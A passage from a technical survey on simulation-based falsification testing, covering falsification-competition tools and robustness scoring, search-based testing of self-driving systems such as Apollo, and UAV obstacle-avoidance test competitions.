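Many of the requirements are easy to break. Random sampling broke 15 of the 29 in this setting in all ten attempts, so breaking those is little evidence that a tool is effective.

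CRLFal had the most consistent results on the models it was tested on, the gearbox and a line of five cars following one another. It found a violation in 158 of 160 attempts, although its team limited it to 100 simulations per attempt. Both failures were on the hardest rule for the cars, which requires the gap between the last two to keep returning to a safe size. Random sampling and ARIsTEO never found a violation of that rule, and ATheNA did so once. ForeSee and CRLFal each did so eight times, but ForeSee needed 523 simulations on average, while CRLFal needed 44.

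The steam condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. Some entrants in 2026 didn't attempt this problem, and none of the others broke the requirement. FReaK, which didn't take part that year, had broken it in all ten attempts in 2025, after 45 simulations on average, so several tools can miss the same failure.

Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner. The tools attempted different sets of requirements, some needed tuning for each requirement, and Ψ-TaLiRo split its 1,500 simulations across all of a model's requirements.

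Counting simulations also leaves out the time a tool spends choosing them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool, LLM-Falsifier, found a violation of the speed limit on its first simulation in all ten attempts. With its strongest language model, each iteration on the gearbox took 82 seconds, long enough to run more than 200 ordinary gearbox simulations. The delay is worthwhile for the speed limit, where 15,000 random tests found no violation, but not for the engine limit, where random sampling finds one within seconds. An 82-second delay would hardly matter for a model like the satellite.

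### Why robustness can mislead

Under one gearbox rule, if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 35 mph for the first four seconds. As with any "if" rule, the robustness is the larger of two numbers: the engine's peak rpm minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in those four seconds. Here are four invented runs.

| Run | Engine peak (rpm) | Speed peak (mph) | Engine score | Speed score | Robustness |
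|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,500 | 34 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| B | 3,400 | 20 | 400 | 15 | 400 |
| C | 2,900 | 20 | −100 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 2,900 | 36 | −100 | −1 | −1 |

Only D breaks the rule. A search would rank B above A, even though A is almost fast enough, because a difference of hundreds of revolutions per minute outweighs a difference of a few miles per hour. With this *scale problem*, the search first moves toward gentle driving, and speed affects the ranking only after that.

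Dividing each score by the range of its signal only partly solves this. With ranges of 5,000 rpm and 150 mph, A and B both score 0.1, so the search no longer ranks B first, but it doesn't rank A first either.

ForeSee avoids the comparison by scoring one part of the formula at a time and treating the other parts as true or false. A tree search learns which parts are worth scoring, and an ordinary optimiser then works on those. On this rule and two similar ones, ForeSee needed between 108 and 252 simulations on average, compared with 157 to 472 for random sampling. CRLFal, with its step-by-step reward, needed 34 to 53.

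An "if" in a requirement can also create a plateau, or flat fitness landscape. If the condition never becomes true, the run satisfies the rule without testing it. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) therefore reports separately how often ships obeyed the navigation rules in encounters where the rules applied.

The gear rules are also difficult because a gear is either engaged or not. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that the robustness stayed at fixed levels such as 0.5. Even with its strongest language model, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of the rules for first and fourth gear in 100 simulations per attempt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest telling the language model how engine speed determines the gear, so that it has a quantity it can adjust gradually. For an ordinary search, an engineer can provide such a quantity with a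 score based on the pedals.

It also helps to report the output signals and the moment that determined the robustness score. In a test with a small language model, adding this information to the prompt reduced the average number of simulations needed to break the rule in the table from 34 to 10.

### Estimating how much of the search space fails

Ψ-TaLiRo also includes *Part-X*, the only entry that estimated what share of inputs break the requirement. Part-X divides the search space into regions, predicts the robustness in each from nearby simulations, and splits the regions it can't yet classify. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for that share.

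Some of the intervals look plausible. With free signal shapes, Part-X estimated that between 9% and 18% of inputs violate the engine limit. Random sampling needed 7.6 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that about 13% of inputs do. For the speed limit, Part-X's interval was 0% to 0.07%.

Other intervals can't be right. For the second-gear rule with step signals, Part-X reported an interval from zero to zero, although it had found violations in all ten attempts. Random sampling broke this rule about once in 74 simulations, so the true share is roughly 1.3%. The interval for the steam condenser with free signal shapes was also zero to zero, despite FReaK's earlier success. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse these results in depth. Until someone explains the contradictions, an engineer shouldn't use such an interval as evidence of safety. Even a correct interval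 would describe the search space, not how often the failure occurs in use.

### Neural-network controllers and full systems

Most of these tools treat the controller as a black box, so they can test a neural network without any changes. But it is harder to guess which inputs will make a network violate a requirement. One of the competition's models uses a network to hold a magnet at a requested height. The signals' names don't indicate which sequence of heights will cause a violation, and LLM-Falsifier found one in only one of ten attempts. Random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 39 simulations on average.

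Loosening the requirement a little made a large difference to the results. When the organisers raised the permitted error from about 3% to 4% of the requested height, random sampling with free signal shapes found no violations in 15,000 simulations, but ForeSee still found them in nine of ten attempts.

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines model checking, a formal method, with falsification to test controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It uses both because the model checking relies on a simplified model built from recorded runs, and that model may be inaccurate or incomplete.

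Testing a controller that reacts to a detailed environment requires a much larger search space than ten pedal positions. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) treats the search as a route-planning problem. The method builds up a failing run from partial simulations, so it doesn't have to start every test from the beginning. It did better than the alternatives on a simulated car that uses a neural network to avoid obstacles.

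The competition's models are much simpler than a complete driving or flight system. In the F-16 benchmark, the search sets only the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. The five-car model has 13 blocks and no cameras, pedestrians or traffic lights. A method that needs 500 simulations finishes in about three minutes on the gearbox model but would take over four hours if each run took 30 seconds.

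In their reflections on domain knowledge, Formica and colleagues point out that more realistic benchmarks are hard to obtain because companies rarely publish their Simulink models. They cite a project on electric bicycles in which testing took 100 days, not counting the time needed to learn about the product. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, by Chang, Vargas and colleagues, applies falsification to traffic, using reinforcement learning to look for driving manoeuvres that make other vehicles crash.

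## Self-driving cars

Researchers first used search to test single driving functions, such as pedestrian warnings, and later moved on to complete driving systems. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and list Apollo, a complete driving system, as the system under test in none of the 13 from 2016 to 2019, but in 5 of the 19 from 2020 and 2021.

### Single functions and how they interfere

In 2016, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested a pedestrian warning system from IEE, a company in Luxembourg. The system divides the area ahead of the car into zones and shows a red, orange or yellow warning, depending on where the pedestrian is. The search minimised three scores at once: the distance from the pedestrian to the car, the distance from the pedestrian to the red zone, and the time to collision. It could only change how the car and the pedestrian moved, so engineers had to set the weather,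 the road and any parked cars by hand in the simulator.

It is unclear how much the surrogate model contributed to the search's lead over random sampling. The surrogate cut the average number of simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9, but over 40 runs the results were not significantly better than those of NSGA-II alone. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also simulated 1,000 scenarios to train and check the surrogate, which at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, far longer than the 150-minute searches. The surrogate may still reduce the risk of a poor run, since the worst run with it was much better than the worst run without it. The researchers compared Pareto fronts instead of counting failures, so the study doesn't show how many more failures the guided search found.

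In 2018 the group published two more studies of IEE's systems. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) tested an automatic emergency brake. They varied the same five numbers as before, plus rain or snow, fog, visibility and the shape of the road. They counted a scenario as critical if the system recognised the pedestrian with more than 50% certainty and the car still hit them at over 30 km/h.

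The search used a decision tree to concentrate NSGA-II on regions where most scenarios were critical, as in the parking experiment by Nejati and colleagues. It rebuilt the tree every five generations from all the simulations so far. Over a run, the critical regions shrank from an average of 17% of the search space to 3.5%. In 15 runs of 24 hours each, this method found 731 distinct critical scenarios, compared with 411 for NSGA-II alone. The study had no random baseline.

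An engineer can learn more from these regions than from a list of failures. In one of them, the car drove at more than 36.6 km/h around a bend with a radius of 15 to 40 metres while a pedestrian crossed slowly. On a bend, the pedestrian enters the camera's view late, which leaves little time to brake. Three senior engineers at IEE, two of whom had no part in the research, found the descriptions of the regions easy to understand and consistent with their experience.

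The other 2018 study, *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues), looked for failures that arise only when several functions run together. It tested a system with cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. Each function sends its own commands to the brakes and throttle, and an integration program selects which to follow. If cruise control sends a command to accelerate while pedestrian protection sends one to brake, a fixed rule can give priority to the pedestrian. Other conflicts can't be settled by a fixed rule. For example, at a light that is about to turn red, the right choice depends on the car's speed, the weather and the distance to the car behind.

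The search algorithm, FITEST, varied the positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, and also the position of a traffic sign and the density of the fog. A test revealed an interaction failure if the car broke a safety requirement with all four functions active but met it when the function responsible for that requirement ran alone. The fitness function combined three measures: how close the test came to running each branch of the integration program, how close the car came to breaking a requirement, and whether one function unsafely overrode another.

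IEE had written two versions of the integration program. The table gives the average number of interaction failures per 12-hour search, over 20 repetitions.

| What guided the search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches and closeness to failure | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| All three measures | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches ran every branch of the integration program, so a tester who stopped at full code coverage would have missed most of these failures.

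IEE's engineers watched simulations of four failures the researchers had picked at random. They agreed that interactions between functions had caused all four, confirmed that they had not known about these failures, and found ways to change the integration program to prevent them. *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems*, a follow-up study, tested a method that makes such changes automatically and deals with the most severe failures first.

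### Lane keeping and the road competitions

IEE kept its integration rules confidential, so other researchers could not try their tools on the same software. Lane keeping was a better shared task because it needs only a road, a simulator and freely available driving software. *SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first competition between tools that generate roads for this task.

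The organisers gave each tool two hours to find roads on which BeamNG.AI, the driver built into the BeamNG simulator, left its lane. All roads were flat and had two lanes with grass on both sides, and the weather was always sunny. The car drove at up to 70 km/h, and a run failed if more than 85% of the car was outside the lane. In a second set-up, the tools had five hours, the car had no speed limit, and the threshold was 95%.

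Frenetic and GABExploit, a genetic algorithm that uses Bézier curves, each found at least ten times as many failures as any of the other three entries, which averaged fewer than two failures in two hours. GABExploit found more than 80 failures in some runs and none in others. Swat, one of the less successful entries, generated random roads without any search. It produced 144 valid roads in two hours, more than Frenetic's 134, so Frenetic's lead came from choosing better roads.

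The organisers also scored the variety of each tool's failures. They compared the 60 metres of road around each failure with the road around the least similar failure, then averaged the differences. A serious weakness of this score is that a tool that finds 99 identical failures and one very different one scores as highly as a tool that finds only two failures with nothing in common, because each of the 99 is compared only with the odd one out. Panichella and colleagues themselves called for better metrics.

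*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) scored tools using a map of failures like DeepHyperion's. The map has four features: how many directions the road near the failure covers, how sharply that road bends, how much the steering varied, and how close the car was to the edge of the lane. Each feature has ten intervals, which gives 10,000 cells. A tool's score for a run is the number of cells its failures occupy, divided by the number that all tools together reached across all their runs, so identical failures count only once.

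The tools tested two drivers, with three hours per run. BeamNG.AI knows the whole road in advance. DAVE-2, an end-to-end network that steers using camera images, drove at up to 25 km/h and failed if more than 10% of the car was outside the lane. The table gives averages per run. The final score is the sum of the average scores for the two drivers, so the maximum is 2.

| Tool | Roads for BeamNG.AI | Valid | BeamNG.AI failures | DAVE-2 failures | Final score |
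|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 278 | 96% | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 323 | 95% | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 736 | 54% | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 295 | 100% | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 224 | 98% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 429 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

CRAG, the winner, builds roads from combinations of lengths and curvatures. WOGAN, which generates roads with a neural network, tested BeamNG.AI on about 400 valid roads, but only 6% of them caused a failure, compared with 16% of CRAG's. RoadSign found far fewer failures than WOGAN when testing BeamNG.AI, but more when testing DAVE-2, so a tool that does well on one driving system may do badly on another.

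Even CRAG's runs reached only about 11% of the squares that all the tools together reached. An engineer who ran the best tool once would have missed most of the kinds of failure the competition uncovered. No competitor working alone could have measured this, because the calculation requires results from many tools under the same conditions. The shared task was narrow, though, with no traffic, junctions or bad weather. BeamNG.AI also doesn't have to detect anything, so none of its failures came from errors in perception.

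### Searching for dangerous traffic

*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested Apollo, a complete driving system, by keeping the road fixed and changing how other vehicles drove. The search varied when these vehicles changed lanes and their target speeds, which ranged from 0 to 41 metres per second.

Its fitness function is the car's *safety potential*, the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs for a comfortable stop. Lower values mean greater danger. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. If only 40 metres are free, its safety potential is −10 metres.

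A genetic algorithm searched for traffic that lowered the safety potential. When it found a near miss, it paused while a local search tried small variations of that scenario. If the scores stopped improving, the tool restarted with scenarios as different as possible from those it had tried.

AV-Fuzzer found 13 scenarios in which Apollo crashed, while adaptive stress testing found five and random testing found one in the same time. Li and colleagues counted only crashes in which Apollo had failed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead or to give way, which excludes many crashes that other drivers cause. They sorted the 13 into five types, each with a different cause in the software. AV-Fuzzer found all five types within 20 hours, while existing methods found at most two in 200 hours. Two of the types resembled real accidents in reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles,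 so at least some of the simulated failures were realistic.

*DriveFuzz* presents a tool that varies more of the scenario than AV-Fuzzer does. Its oracles come from real traffic rules, and its fitness function measures driving quality from the physical state of the car. The tool exposed 30 new bugs in Autoware and Behavior Agent, a driver that comes with the CARLA simulator, and three bugs in CARLA itself. These are counts of software faults, so they aren't comparable with AV-Fuzzer's 13 crashes, several of which had the same cause. A diagnosis of a software fault is more credible once the system's developers agree with it, as IEE's engineers did for the four failures they watched.

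Other tools search for scenarios in which the car breaks traffic laws. *LawBreaker* expresses these laws in temporal logic, whereas *VioHawk* (2024) describes a tool that turns them into forbidden areas on the map. While a light is red, for example, the junction is forbidden, and the tool changes the scenario to try to make the car enter it. On a benchmark of 42 scenarios in which Apollo breaks the law, VioHawk reproduced 3.1 to 13.3 times as many violations as existing tools. This shows that it finds known violations quickly, but not how many unknown ones it would find.

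A search can also reward scenarios in which the car under test behaves in new ways. BehAVExplor does this because different behaviour may lead to different violations, as Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*. Their tool, EVITA, applies a similar idea to several automated cars at once.

### Several automated cars in one test

In most tests, the other vehicles follow a script or a simple model of driving. Cavaleri and colleagues show a case in which an automated car safely avoids a scripted one. When a second automated car replaces the scripted car, keeping its start and destination, the two automated cars collide. Each car plans its path based on what it expects the other to do, and both keep changing their plans.

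EVITA, from July 2026, searches for scenarios with many such reactions. It varies the timing of the traffic lights and each car's starting position, starting speed and destination. A mutation can also add or remove a car, and a crossover combines some cars from each of two scenarios.

The search counts *interactions*, which are moments when a car changes its planned path because of something around it. EVITA identifies them in two steps:

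1. It checks whether the car has made a substantially new plan. For FrenetiX, which recalculates its path continually, EVITA compares each plan with the previous one and adds up the distances between the positions they give for the same moments. If these distances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 metres, the total is 1.6 metres. A total above a set threshold counts as a new plan.
2. It checks whether another car, a traffic light or a sign could explain the change. Apollo makes this easy because its planner sends a message with the reason for each new path.

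EVITA then sorts the interactions into eight types, according to whether the end of the planned path moved forwards, backwards, left, right or diagonally. NSGA-II optimises three scores:

- the number of interactions, which should be high;
- the difference from earlier scenarios, which should also be high;
- the number of cars, which should be low.

EVITA calculates the difference by counting the interactions of each type and comparing the counts with those of the most similar earlier scenario. For example, if both scenarios have four interactions to the left, but the new one has three backwards and the earlier one has none, the difference is 3. The third score stops the search from increasing the number of interactions simply by filling the road with cars.

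Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, a genetic algorithm that also tests several automated cars but uses the traffic-rule oracles themselves as fitness functions. They ran each tool ten times. On FrenetiX, the tools had three hours, up to eight cars and five maps of real suburban roads and motorways. On Apollo, they had up to five cars and one map of city streets. The paper gives the Apollo time budget as 24 hours in one place and 12 in another, but the reported rate of one scenario every 76 to 92 seconds fits 12.

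On FrenetiX, EVITA caused more interactions and more types of collision than DoppelTest on all five maps, and more collisions on four of them. On Apollo, it caused 53 collisions of 14 types, while DoppelTest caused 30 of 4 types. A type is a combination of the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle. Most collisions happened at relative speeds of around 10 or 20 km/h and came from failed attempts to overtake. EVITA also caused Apollo to break the speed limit and run red lights more often. Most of its FrenetiX scenarios had two to four cars, while most of DoppelTest's had five to eight, so developers would find EVITA's easier to analyse.

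Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The results for FrenetiX fit this explanation, but those for Apollo don't. On Apollo, EVITA and DoppelTest caused about the same number of interactions, and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied. Yet EVITA found more than three times as many types of collision. Different starting speeds probably don't explain this, because EVITA's results held up when all its cars started from rest, as they do in DoppelTest. The comparison had no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much either search gains from its fitness functions.

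Every car in a given test runs the same software under test, so nobody can blame a collision on an unrealistic scripted driver. But cars from different manufacturers may misjudge one another in other ways.

### What changes for end-to-end driving systems

Several of these methods need access to parts of the driving system. EVITA reads the messages from Apollo's planner, and FITEST's failure check runs each function alone. Calò and colleagues changed a planner's settings to find out whether a collision was avoidable. An end-to-end system has no separate planner or functions to examine. EVITA could still compare one path with the next if the system's model returns a path, but not if it returns only a steering angle, as DAVE-2 does.

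Testers can still judge such a system by how the car moves, as Tran and colleagues did with their model of a careful human driver. This shows that the car should have avoided a crash, but not whether it failed to detect the other vehicle or detected it and made a poor decision. The two faults might need different fixes.

Testing end-to-end systems also requires realistic images. With Apollo, testers can bypass the cameras and supply the true positions of surrounding objects, as in the *LawBreaker* experiments. An end-to-end system needs the images themselves, so a badly drawn pedestrian could cause a failure that would never happen on the road, and an image that is too clean could hide a real failure. The organisers of the 2023 competition reduced this problem by training DAVE-2 on images from the simulator they used for the tests. If a network were trained on real roads, the simulator's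 images would differ from its training data, and its failures would be harder to interpret.

Developers can't fix a fault in a neural network by correcting a line of code, so they usually have to retrain it. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that a learned driving system committed fewer violations in a new round of testing after further training on the violations that a search had found.

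Retraining can also make a system worse in other situations, as with the version of InterFuser that no longer stopped for a pedestrian in the rain. Developers should therefore run a new search after retraining, as well as repeating the scenarios that failed before. A network trained on those scenarios may pass them without improving on similar ones.

### What developers disclose

Developers often summarize their simulation testing as a total number of miles. According to Zhong and colleagues, Waymo had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles by 2021. This exceeds the 11 billion miles in the road-testing estimate given earlier, but simulated miles are not equivalent to road miles because they can include the same dangerous junction thousands of times, with many versions of the software. A mileage total also leaves out how many scenarios the car failed and how many of those failures engineers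 reproduced on a physical car.

Waymo's paper on collision avoidance testing (Kusano et al.) is more informative because it describes the kinds of conflict the company tests and what the company expects of the car. Robotaxi recalls reveal some faults that testing missed.

Companies also disclose some of their practices when they work with researchers. IEE allowed Ben Abdessalem and colleagues to publish failure counts and simulations of the four failures its engineers had discussed, but not the rules that caused the failures. The company in the study by Song and colleagues revealed its priorities and some of its methods.

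Baidu discloses much more, since anyone can download Apollo's code and test it. This is one reason so many studies use Apollo, but their results go out of date quickly. Li and colleagues note that Baidu releases updates every week. They tested version 3.5 in 2020, and by 2021 other researchers were testing version 6.0. A failure reported in a published study may no longer occur in the current version, and engineers have to rerun the scenario to find out.

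## Drones

A drone has to choose its own way around each obstacle, unlike a car under test, which follows a road. Researchers usually test obstacle avoidance on PX4, an open-source autopilot with an add-on module that detects obstacles by camera and steers around them. The drone flies a fixed list of waypoints, and a search algorithm adjusts the position and size of boxes to make the drone fly too close to one of them.

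### Boxes along a fixed route

Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024) ran the first unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) Testing Competition and set out rules for this task in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*. A test may contain up to four boxes, which must stand on the ground inside a marked rectangle and not overlap. Each box must be more than 10 metres tall so that the drone has to fly around it. A wall across the whole route is invalid because it leaves the drone no safe way through. A test exposes unsafe behaviour if the drone passes within 1.5 metres of a box, even if it then completes its mission.

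The tests run on Aerialist, an open-source test bench. Aerialist reads a file that describes the drone's settings, its mission, the simulated world and any commands sent during the flight. It then builds the PX4 software, connects it to a simulator such as Gazebo, flies the mission and saves the flight log. A test generator only has to write the file and read the log. But the flights are slow. According to *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation* (Shrinah and Bennett, 2025), 1,000 simulated flights take about 100 hours, or six minutes each.

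### Rebuilding a real flight and making it harder

*Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) presented a tool now known as Surrealist. The tool first uses the log of a real flight to find simulated obstacles that make the simulated drone fly the same path. It then adds an obstacle and moves it until the flight becomes dangerous.

Replaying the pilot's commands in the simulator would not reproduce the path, because the drone's weight, motors and wind conditions differ between the simulation and the real flight. Surrealist therefore compares the paths themselves, using *dynamic time warping*. This method pairs up the points of two paths, allowing a point on one path to be paired with several on the other, and adds the distances between the pairs. Suppose one drone is at 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres in successive seconds, and another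 hovers for a second first, so it is at 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Comparing the first four seconds directly gives a total difference of 3 metres. Dynamic time warping pairs both of the second drone's zeros with the first drone's zero and gives a difference of 0, since the paths are the same.

Both phases use a greedy search that changes one property of a box at a time:

1. Move or resize the box by 4 metres, or rotate it by 30 degrees, once in each direction.
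2. Simulate both versions several times and keep the better one if it improves on the best so far.
3. Double the step after a series of improvements in one direction. Halve it if both versions were worse.
4. Go on to the next property when the improvements stop, and repeat the whole round until it brings no improvement or the budget is gone.

For the first phase, Khatiri and colleagues flew a real quadcopter to a point about 20 metres away, past a 12-metre cargo container in an empty car park. They started the search with a simulated 3-metre cube in one of two positions and ran it ten times from each. The search reduced the largest gap between the real and simulated paths from 6.9 to 1.1 metres on average for one starting position, and from 2.3 to 1.1 metres for the other. Measured by dynamic time warping, the final simulated paths differed from the real one by about 60. Repeated simulations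 of a single unchanged test differed from one another by almost as much (58.5), so further searching could have improved the match only slightly.

The search found different boxes in different runs, so it reproduces the path without identifying the obstacle. This is enough for a single flight, but two boxes that produce the same path may affect the drone differently when another obstacle is nearby.

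The second phase minimises this score:

score = smallest total distance to all the boxes at any one moment + 2 × smallest distance to any box

If the drone's closest approach is 2 metres from one box while the other is 5 metres away, the score is 7 + 4 = 11. If it flies through a gap with 1.5 metres on each side, the score is 3 + 3 = 6. The search therefore favours narrow gaps.

In the experiment, one box stood on a 50-metre leg of the flight, and a second started 15 metres to its right, where it had no effect. All ten searches found a position for the second box that led to crashes, after trying 37 positions on average. Each position took ten simulations, which ran in parallel and finished in about six and a half minutes. When Khatiri and colleagues repeated the best tests, the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box in 84% of the runs, including the 25% in which it crashed. Its route varied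 between identical tests, and the danger came from a gap between the boxes that PX4 only sometimes tried to fly through. With the boxes closer together, the drone always went around the left side and stayed safe.

This experiment started from a simulated flight, not the one in the car park. The study shows that each phase works separately, but not that varying a real flight leads to failures a real drone would repeat. Researchers have since also used Surrealist on a walking robot.

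### Moving obstacles

*StellaUAV* (Schmidt and Pretschner, 2022) covers a wider range of surroundings. It takes a type of scenario, such as two medium-sized moving obstacles over flat land in heavy fog, and searches for the obstacle positions and speeds that bring the drone closest to a violation. The fitness is the drone's smallest distance to an obstacle minus the distance it should keep (1 metre by default in PX4), so a negative value is a violation.

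They tested PX4 on 32 types of scenario, chosen so that every pair of settings, such as strong wind and a small obstacle, appeared together in at least one type. NSGA-II ran three times on each type, with 500 simulations per run. It found violations in 27 types, all with at least one moving obstacle. The other five types had only stationary obstacles, and their 7,500 simulations produced no violations.

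The types with more obstacles weren't always more dangerous. One of the safe types had four stationary obstacles, in light wind and fog. In another type, a single small box moving in light wind and clear air caused between 7 and 37 violations per run. The most dangerous type, with two moving obstacles, averaged 243 violations in 500 tests.

The moving obstacles flew in straight lines, and Schmidt and Pretschner excluded very high speeds so that the drone had a reasonable chance to react. This makes unavoidable violations less likely, but the fitness function doesn't check whether the drone could have avoided each violation.

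Stationary obstacles can also cause crashes, as the Surrealist experiment showed. Schmidt and Pretschner again searched five types of scenario with stationary obstacles, using NSGA-II, two other algorithms, and sequences of these algorithms in which each starts from the best results of the one before. One sequence found violations in a scenario type that had appeared safe when searched with NSGA-II alone. One repetition of this second study took about 52 days of simulation time.

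### How the competition scores a test

The UAV Testing Competition uses only stationary boxes. In 2024, each tool had 200 simulations per mission to find unsafe flights. The organisers then repeated each selected test five times and gave points for every run:

- 5 points if the drone came within 0.25 metres of a box;
- 2 points for 0.25 to 1 metre;
- 1 point for 1 to 1.5 metres;
- no points otherwise.

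The score of a test is

score = 10 × average points / (number of boxes² × average flight time in minutes)

Suppose a test has two boxes, and in five runs the drone's smallest distances are 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.8 metres. The runs get 5, 2, 2, 1 and 0 points, an average of 2. If the flights take four minutes on average, the score is 20 / (4 × 4) = 1.25. With a third box and the same results, it would be 20 / (9 × 4) = 0.56. A third box therefore raises the score only if it multiplies the average points by more than 2.25 or shortens the flight.

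The organisers randomly selected up to 20 tests from each tool's collection. They gave every remaining test half the average score and reduced the total by the share of tests with almost identical flight paths. If a tool submitted 60 tests, and the 20 selected averaged 1.25 with a quarter of them too similar, it would score (25 + 25) × 0.75 = 37.5, half of it from the 40 tests that the organisers never ran.

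The table gives the official 2024 scores over six missions. The last column adds up the scores for the three missions the organisers reused in later years.

| Tool | How it places the boxes | Tests submitted | Six missions | Three missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOGAN-UAV | Generative neural network | 414 | 53.69 | 23.30 |
| TUMB | Tree search that adds one box at a time | 707 | 52.00 | 9.97 |
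| CAMBA | Mutation guided by earlier flight logs | 234 | 41.11 | 15.00 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | Map of different failures | 83 | 21.31 | 10.04 |
| AmbieGen | Evolutionary search for long detours | 358 | 18.47 | 4.90 |
| Surrealist | Greedy search | 43 | 9.67 | 5.78 |
| TAIiST | Language model | 88 | 5.81 | 2.81 |

TUMB nearly won across six missions but scored less than half as much as WOGAN-UAV on the three later ones, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of missions.

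In 2025 the organisers cut the budget to 100 simulations and stopped giving credit for tests they hadn't run. Each tool chose its own 20 tests. *SBFT tool competition 2025* (Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues, 2025) reports that five tools entered, two at the SBFT workshop and the other three at the testing conference ICST.

The organisers also began to rank tools separately on test diversity, measured by how much the areas of different tests overlapped. Each tool got one rank for failures and one for diversity on each mission. Its final score was 0.75 times the sum of its failure ranks plus 0.25 times the sum of its diversity ranks, and lower scores were better. The table shows the combined results that Shrinah and Bennett reported.

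| Tool | Failure score, mission 2 | Mission 4 | Mission 5 | Sum of diversity ranks | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Random | 5.25 | 9.30 | 2.71 | 11 | 6.50 |
| Evolv-1 | 9.02 | 1.08 | 2.93 | 10 | 7.75 |
| TGen-UQ | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.00 | 4 | 10.75 |
| PALM | 0.14 | 3.58 | 0.80 | 15 | 12.00 |
| Surrealist | 4.16 | 1.93 | 0.11 | 18 | 12.00 |
| OptObstacles | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5 | 13.25 |

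On mission 4, all 20 of PALM's tests brought the drone within 1.5 metres of a box, compared with 12 of Pseudo-Random's, but Pseudo-Random's failure score was more than twice as high. Besides the number of failures, the score rewards very close passes, short flights and few boxes, and PALM sometimes used three. Small collections had an advantage in diversity, because it's easier to keep six tests different than 20. TGen-UQ, which learns where to put boxes by trial and error (*TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, 2025), submitted only five or six tests per mission.

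In 2026, failures counted for 50% of the ranking. The variety of the boxes and the variety of the resulting flights counted for 25% each, so diversity's total share rose from a quarter to a half.

### Why a hand-designed trap competed with search

Pseudo-Random, the 2025 winner, doesn't evolve its tests. In *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, Shrinah and Eder (2025) built it around a weakness they knew of in PX4's planner. The planner repeatedly computes a tree of possible paths and prefers those that point towards the goal.

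The trap consists of two long boxes. The first crosses the drone's route at an angle, with a third of its length on one side and two thirds on the other. The planner follows the shorter part because this keeps the drone pointed more directly at its goal. Once past the end, the drone turns back towards the goal and reaches the second box, which stands at a right angle to the first and is 1.75 times as long. The drone has to fly an S-shaped path through the narrow space between them. The generator varies the first box's size, angle and position at random and places the second box to match.

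Before using the full simulator, the generator checks each test in a simplified one, which runs PX4's real planner but replaces the flight controller and the drone's physics with a few rules, such as a top speed of 3 metres per second. The full simulator runs only the tests for which the simplified one predicts a distance below 1.5 metres. By Shrinah and Bennett's figures, 1,000 such predictions take about an hour and a half.

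This knowledge is valuable because each mission allows only 100 simulations. An evolutionary search would complete only a few generations and might place many of its first boxes where the drone never flies. The scoring formula also suits a trap that needs only two boxes.

Evolv-1, a tool based on an evolutionary algorithm and described in *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), had higher failure scores than Pseudo-Random on two of the three missions. Pseudo-Random won because of its large lead on mission 4. Nobody has tested the trap without the simplified simulator, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

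This trap might not work on a different planner, so engineers would have to study that planner and design a new trap. The generator also can't find kinds of failure that its designers did not anticipate.

### One surrogate for several missions

In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) replaced the simplified simulator with a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to a box. They trained and checked it on 2,716 simulated tests of one mission, a single straight flight past two boxes. At six minutes each, those simulations would take more than 11 days on one simulator, so they asked whether the network could also work for other missions.

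The method assumes that a drone will behave the same way if the boxes are in the same positions relative to its route, whichever way the route points. Suppose the training flight starts at the origin and heads north. A new mission has a leg that starts at (10, 20) and heads east, with a box at (25, 23). The box is 15 metres along the leg and 3 metres to its left, so the program shifts and rotates the scene until the box is at (−3, 15), the same position relative to the training flight. The network then makes its prediction as if this were the training flight.

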